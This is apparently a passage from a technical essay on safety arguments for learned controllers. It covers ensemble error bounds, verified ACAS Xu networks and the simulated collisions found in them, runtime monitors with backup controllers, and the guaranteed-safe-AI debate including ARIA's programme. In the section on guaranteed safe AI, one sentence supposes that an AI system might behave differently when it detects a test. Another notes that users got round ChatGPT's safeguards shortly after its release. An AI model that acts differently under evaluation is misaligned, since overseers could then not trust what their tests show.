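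For the pendulum and the wheeled robot, Wang and colleagues set this factor by hand, as a multiple of the ensemble's standard deviation. Conformal prediction could replace the hand-tuned value with one that covers 99 per cent of states. That would still not satisfy their safety theorem, which requires every state to be covered.

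## Building the safety argument and finding what the bound leaves out

A failure probability or a certified bound describes only the network. To draw a conclusion about harm, an engineer needs a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For a learned controller, the engineer must reason from the size of the network's error to the behaviour of the plant. One false premise invalidates the argument, so the engineer should label each premise as proved, estimated, assumed, or monitored while the system runs.

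### The premises behind one pendulum controller

The simulated inverted pendulum of Wang and colleagues is small enough to write out the whole chain. The controller has to keep the state out of a set of failure states until a fixed time $T$. An ensemble of networks models the plant as

$$\dot x = \bar f_1(x) + d_1 + \big(\bar f_2(x) + d_2\big)\,u$$

where $\bar f_1$ and $\bar f_2$ are averages over the networks and $d_1$ and $d_2$ are unknown errors. Wang and colleagues limit each error to a multiple of the standard deviation among the networks, so the total error they allow for depends on the torque $u$.

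Suppose the limits are 0.1 rad/s² for $d_1$ and 0.04 rad/s² per newton metre for $d_2$. The predicted acceleration may then be wrong by up to 0.1 rad/s² with the motor off and 0.22 rad/s² at 3 N m. If 3 N m is the largest torque, a limit that did not depend on torque would have to be 0.22 rad/s² everywhere, and the safe set would be smaller. To allow for the worst errors within the limits, the controller applies full torque where it is certain to help and none where the errors could reverse its effect.

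| Premise | Status |
|---|---|
| The acceleration depends only on angle, velocity and torque, and linearly on torque | Assumed |
| The ensemble's errors stay within the limits at every state | Estimated from the disagreement among the networks |
| The computed safe set is accurate | Estimated by a numerical solution of the Hamilton–Jacobi equation |
| The controller receives the exact state and its torque acts at once | Assumed |
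| The pendulum starts inside the safe set | Can be monitored by measuring the state first |
| If all of this holds, the pendulum avoids the failure states until time $T$ | Proved |

The theorem establishes only the premise in the last row. If an assessor gives each of the other five premises a 1 per cent chance of being false, the argument supports safety with a probability of at least 95 per cent, and a better theorem would not raise that figure.

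The ensemble learns from the plant's behaviour, so the premise about its errors covers both approximation error and plant mismatch. If the engineer had equations for the pendulum, the argument would need a separate premise for each. A solver could prove that the network is within $\epsilon$ of the equations, but the claim that the equations are within $\delta$ of the pendulum would still be an estimate.

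### ACAS Xu: verified networks and simulated collisions

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Once a second, it either reports no conflict or advises a weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turn to the left or right. Its designers computed the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a very large table. For an early prototype, researchers trained neural networks to reproduce the table in a thousandth of the space.

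The prototype has 45 networks, each with six layers of 50 neurons. The previous advisory and the time until the two aircraft reach the same altitude determine which network runs. Its inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and both speeds. It returns a score for each of the five advisories, and the system issues the one with the best score. A uniform error bound of $\epsilon$ on the scores would therefore not guarantee the same advice as the table, because errors of up to $\epsilon$ can reverse the order of two scores that differ by less than $2\epsilon$.

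These networks became a standard test for verification software, including the solver that Guy Katz and colleagues presented in 2017. Most of this work checks open-loop properties, which concern a single evaluation of a network. One such property requires a turn if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. But a network can satisfy this property for every relevant input and still steer the aircraft into a collision, because the property does not cover where the turn takes the aircraft or which advisories follow.

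Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that the closed loop is safe under assumptions that favour the system. They assumed that the intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the aircraft follows each advisory exactly and immediately.

#### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran round the aircraft's relative position, heading and speeds to a grid before the networks run. The networks then have finitely many possible inputs, so a computer can evaluate the networks on them directly, whatever the networks' size or architecture.

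Bak and Tran count a state as unsafe if the aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally and at the same altitude. When states are rounded to a grid of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, 1,267,200 sets cover all the unsafe states, including every possible previous advisory. For each set, the algorithm computes exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier. It evaluates the networks at those earlier states and keeps only the ones in which they would have given the advisory that leads to the unsafe set. It repeats this, second by second, until no states remain or the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, which is outside the system's range. If they get that far apart, the rounded system has a path from a normal start to a collision. Bak and Tran then replay this path with the original networks and no rounding, and they refine the grid and search again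 if the aircraft miss each other.

The search usually found a collision in less than a minute, and collisions also occurred with the original networks. In one case, a slow aircraft turns as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the intruder still hits it. In another, the aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turns it back into that path. A third lasts 159 seconds. A few seconds before the collision, the advice switches from weak left to strong right, just as the angle to the intruder passes from −180 to 180 degrees. These values describe the same direction but lie at opposite ends of the range for that network input. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause.

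The method also proved that the rounded system is safe in a narrower case, when the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes and involved 3.7 million cases. It does not cover the original networks, so a deployed system would have to round its inputs in the same way for the proof to apply. It also checks the distance only once a second. Two aircraft approaching each other at 2,400 feet per second cross the whole danger zone in 0.42 seconds, so they could pass through it between checks. Bak and Tran point to known methods for closing this gap. The gap does not affect the collisions they found, because an unsafe distance at one check is enough to establish a collision.

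#### What simulation had missed

Earlier researchers had tested the networks in 1.5 million simulated encounters with realistic manoeuvres and sensor noise, and estimated the probability of a near collision at about one in ten thousand. This estimate cannot distinguish failures of the system from failures of the sensors. Bak and Tran ran a hundred batches of 1.5 million simulations each, without noise and with starting conditions spread evenly over the operating range.

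| Encounter | Average collisions per batch | Fastest own aircraft in a simulated collision | Fastest found by backward search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same altitude throughout | 17.07 | 452 ft/s | 882 ft/s |
| Altitudes converging | 0.07 | 343 ft/s | 964 ft/s |

With converging altitudes, at least 93 of the 100 batches contained no collisions. An engineer who ran only one batch would probably have concluded that the system had no such failures.

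Bak and Tran analysed the networks, not the original table, so their results do not show whether the compression or the table's own advice causes a given collision. A certified bound on the compression error could help separate these causes, but it could not establish safety if the table itself is unsafe. The results apply to an early prototype, not to later versions of ACAS Xu.

### When the model does not match the plant

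Favourable assumptions strengthen a counterexample, because a safe system should at least work under ideal conditions, but they weaken a proof of safety, because in practice an intruder may turn and a pilot may respond late. At 1,200 feet per second, a five-second delay amounts to 6,000 feet, twelve times the radius of the danger zone.

A delay is one kind of unmodelled dynamics, which is behaviour that the model's state cannot represent. If the pendulum's motor needs a tenth of a second to build up its torque, the acceleration depends on earlier commands as well as on the angle, the velocity and the present command. The same network input can then have different correct outputs, and training cannot remove the difference. The engineer has to add the motor's actual torque to the state or allow for the largest possible difference as a disturbance.

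Wear slowly uses up a margin that was sufficient at first. A simulator that matches a new shuttle to within 0.15 m/s² leaves 0.08 m/s² of the tolerance for the network's error. If a solver certifies that the network is within 0.05 m/s² of the simulator, a margin of 0.03 m/s² remains. If the brakes lose 0.01 m/s² of deceleration a month, that margin is gone after three months, even though the network's certificate is still valid.

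Sensor error changes the network's input, so the torque can be wrong even if the network copies the pendulum's torque rule perfectly. An angle error of 0.01 radian is enough to push the torque error above the 0.17 N m limit that keeps the rod within 1 degree of upright.

Cameras are harder to handle because their errors depend on the surroundings. Joshi, Hsieh and colleagues (2022), in *GAS*, studied a small vehicle that drives between rows of crops and hits the stems if it strays more than 0.228 metres from the centre line. A neural network estimates its position from camera images. They sampled images at 121 combinations of position and heading, fitted the mean and spread of the network's error, and used the fitted distribution in place of the camera. Their estimated probability of staying safe agreed statistically with that of the full simulation at 99 of 100 time steps. But the simulator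 contained only two types of crop, four growth stages and a chosen range of lighting. The estimate would not reflect the change in errors caused by a dirty lens.

Someone may also change the plant after deployment. If an operator fits the pendulum with a weight of 1.1 kg instead of 1 kg, each newton metre of torque produces 0.909 rad/s² instead of 1. The model's error is then 0.091 per newton metre, more than twice the limit of 0.04 assumed earlier. Checking for disagreement between the networks in the ensemble would not reveal this error, because they were all trained on data from the old weight and still agree with one another.

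### Monitors and backup controllers

Checking some of the premises during operation can reduce the number that have to hold. The Simplex architecture, a common design for this, combines an unverified high-performance controller, a simpler backup controller with a safety proof, and a decision module that switches between them.

Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, derive the switching rule from a barrier function $h$, which is negative at unsafe states. Their proof for the backup controller covers every state where $h$ is positive. Before each control period, the decision module predicts the value $\hat h$ that $h$ will have at the end of the period if the network's proposed action goes ahead. It switches to the backup controller if

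$$\hat h - \lambda \le 0$$

where $\lambda$ is an upper bound on the prediction's error. It also switches if the state is so close to its operating limits that it could cross them within the period, because $\lambda$ is valid only inside those limits.

Suppose $h$ is 0.5, the period is 0.1 seconds and $\lambda$ is 0.05. If the proposed action makes $h$ fall by 3 per second, the result is $0.5 - 0.3 - 0.05 = 0.15$ and the network stays in control. If $h$ falls by 5 per second, the result is −0.05 and the backup takes over.

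The published proof has a gap when the prediction uses second or higher derivatives. It treats $\hat h - \lambda$ as a lower bound on $h$ for the whole period, but $\hat h$ is only the predicted value at the end. If $h$ starts at 0.1 with a first derivative of −6 and a constant second derivative of 120, it falls to −0.05 after 0.05 seconds and returns to 0.1 after 0.1 seconds, the end of the period. The module should therefore check the lowest predicted value during the period. A prediction that uses only the first derivative does not have this problem.

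Damare and colleagues applied the method to a microgrid, a small power grid with its own sources, such as solar panels and batteries. The main controller was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, and the backup was a conventional voltage controller. In a detailed power-system simulator, the design kept the grid safe even under deliberate attacks on the network.

This design needs no bound on the network's error, because the proof covers any proposed action, including a random one. The design still depends on a model of the plant, since the module computes $\hat h$ and $\lambda$ from the plant's equations and the backup's proof uses them too. If the real rate at which $h$ changes can differ from the modelled rate by 1 per second, the rule needs roughly another 0.1 of margin per period, and the backup's proof also needs a margin. A backup can reduce this dependence by assuming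 less. The shuttle's conventional emergency brake requires only that the real deceleration is at least 4 m/s², whereas the network's prediction has to be accurate to 0.23.

#### How a monitor can fail

A monitor can also test the plant model by comparing predicted with measured behaviour. For the pendulum, it could raise an alarm whenever the measured acceleration differs from the prediction by more than the allowed error. With the heavier weight and no friction, the error is $0.091|u|$ and the allowed error is $0.1 + 0.04|u|$, so the alarm does not sound until the torque exceeds about 2 N m. If the pendulum needs that much torque only in an emergency, the monitor will not detect the model error before then.

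The shuttle has the same difficulty, because only hard braking shows its full braking power. Regular test stops would detect wear earlier, but not a brake line that bursts on the way to the obstacle.

False alarms are also a problem. If sensor noise triggers an alarm in one check out of 10,000, a monitor that runs 20 times a second raises about seven false alarms an hour. Requiring three alarms in a row nearly eliminates them if the noise is independent from one check to the next, but it delays the response by 0.1 seconds. At 20 m/s the shuttle covers 2 m in that time, which uses up all the margin left after sensor error and brake delay. Raising the threshold avoids the delay but lets larger mismatches pass.

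Returning control to the network too early can make the two controllers alternate rapidly, so Damare and colleagues return it only if $h$ is likely to stay positive for several periods at its present rate of change. They chose this rule by judgement, but safety does not depend on it because the forward check still runs at every period.

If a faulty sensor gives the network, the monitor and the backup the same wrong distance to the obstacle, the monitor detects no inconsistency and the backup brakes too late. The safety case therefore has to include a separate premise that the monitor's measurements are independent.

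### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes arguments of this kind for AI systems in general. In its approach, a world model describes how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier either proves that the system meets the specification in that model or bounds the probability that it does. For the shuttle, the world model would be the braking equation with a limit on its error, and the specification would be that the shuttle never hits an obstacle.

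They argue that testing alone cannot provide enough assurance. Testers may miss failures, and attackers will search for them. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways round its safeguards within a day of its release. A system might also behave differently when it detects a test. They cite bridge building as a precedent for using theory. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a better understanding of structures later brought the rate below 0.4 per cent.

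The proposal requires the world model to cover all future effects that matter to the specification and, where feasible, to err on the side of including too many possibilities. This extends the plant-mismatch premise from a brake or a pendulum to everything the AI might influence.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that anyone can build such models soon. A proof applies to symbols, and its conclusion holds in the world only as far as the symbols describe it. For example, a verification tool showed that the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars would not fail through its own bugs, but not that the landing would succeed. By his figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50 to about 40 per cent. He also notes that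 no manufacturer of self-driving cars can prove that its car will not crash, despite the large investments and human lives at stake. In biology, he notes, a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one minimal cell.

*Formal Verification is Overrated* makes the same objection about biology. It supports AI tools that produce verified software but denies that they can replace other work on AI safety.

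Defenders reply that the critics attack a stronger claim than the proposals make. One response to Dickson's essay points out that the proposals include DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and that proving this does not require simulating the human body. Steve Omohundro, who had advocated provably safe systems with Max Tegmark, argued in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that engineers should design systems to be verifiable, and that each branch of engineering already has formal models and design rules. Another commenter countered that engineers mostly rely on measurements at the scale they work at, because nobody can derive such models from fundamental physics alone.

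Engineers can measure a shuttle's braking on a dry road and put a defensible limit on the model's error, but they have no comparable limit for what a pedestrian will do next. The approach therefore works best where the specification concerns a few physical quantities within a restricted operating domain. The critics' objection applies more strongly the more the specification involves human behaviour or biology.

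#### Where ARIA's programme stands

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out in 2024 to test these ideas with its Safeguarded AI programme, which has a budget of £59 million and runs until the end of 2027. The original plan was to train specialised AI and demonstrate it in physical applications with quantitative guarantees. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that he had cancelled the training because general AI models were improving faster than he had expected and would soon have many of the required abilities.

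ARIA later also dropped a planned second round of physical applications, although first-round projects continue. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA now funds eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. Ammann succeeded Dalrymple as director. Ammann's revised programme thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, gives another reason for the change of course. The programme had hoped for international agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind verified safeguards, and this had become less likely.

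Physical systems remain a later aim. The thesis describes a main controller, a run-time monitor and a backup controller, with one certificate for all three together, much like the microgrid design. But because the plan has changed, the programme will provide less evidence on whether world models with quantified error are feasible outside narrow settings, which is disputed. The question is easier for software, because the proof is about the program itself and the gap between model and reality is much smaller than for a brake. The thesis cites an earlier American programme whose verified components withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

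#### Cheaper proofs and better knowledge of the plant

In his 2024 reply to Dickson, Omohundro repeated a forecast that AI would prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026. AI has since reached that level, for example in the machine-checked refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026, which Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Engineers already train Lyapunov and barrier networks as control certificates and check them with a solver, but applying AI systems that write general mathematical proofs to such certificates is still a goal in ARIA's programme. Ammann thinks a closed-form stability proof for a network controlling a power grid may be out of reach, and proposes that AI search for a certificate that a small, trusted program can check. ARIA's *Funded projects* includes a theory project on supermartingale certificates, which play a similar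 role to barrier functions in systems with random disturbances.

Control engineers could benefit greatly from proofs that take less computing or tolerate larger errors. The certificate for the groundwater network took four weeks of computing, and many published stability theorems tolerate only impractically small errors. For the pipe with a boundary controller, an exact calculation raised the tolerated error by a factor of ten million. An AI that routinely found such improvements could make many existing theorems usable without new data.

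Dickson predicted that advances in AI would not improve the models behind the proofs in time to matter. Progress in theorem proving does not refute him, because it helps engineers prove what follows from a model, not check whether the model is right. They cannot learn from a proof about the 1 kg pendulum that someone has fitted a heavier weight. AI may help engineers choose better experiments and notice anomalies sooner, but the evidence still has to come from the plant. If engineers want to claim that the shuttle's braking deceleration falls below 4 m/s² in at most one stop in a thousand, the thousands of failure-free tests behind that claim have to be real stops, and the engineers need new tests if the brakes change.
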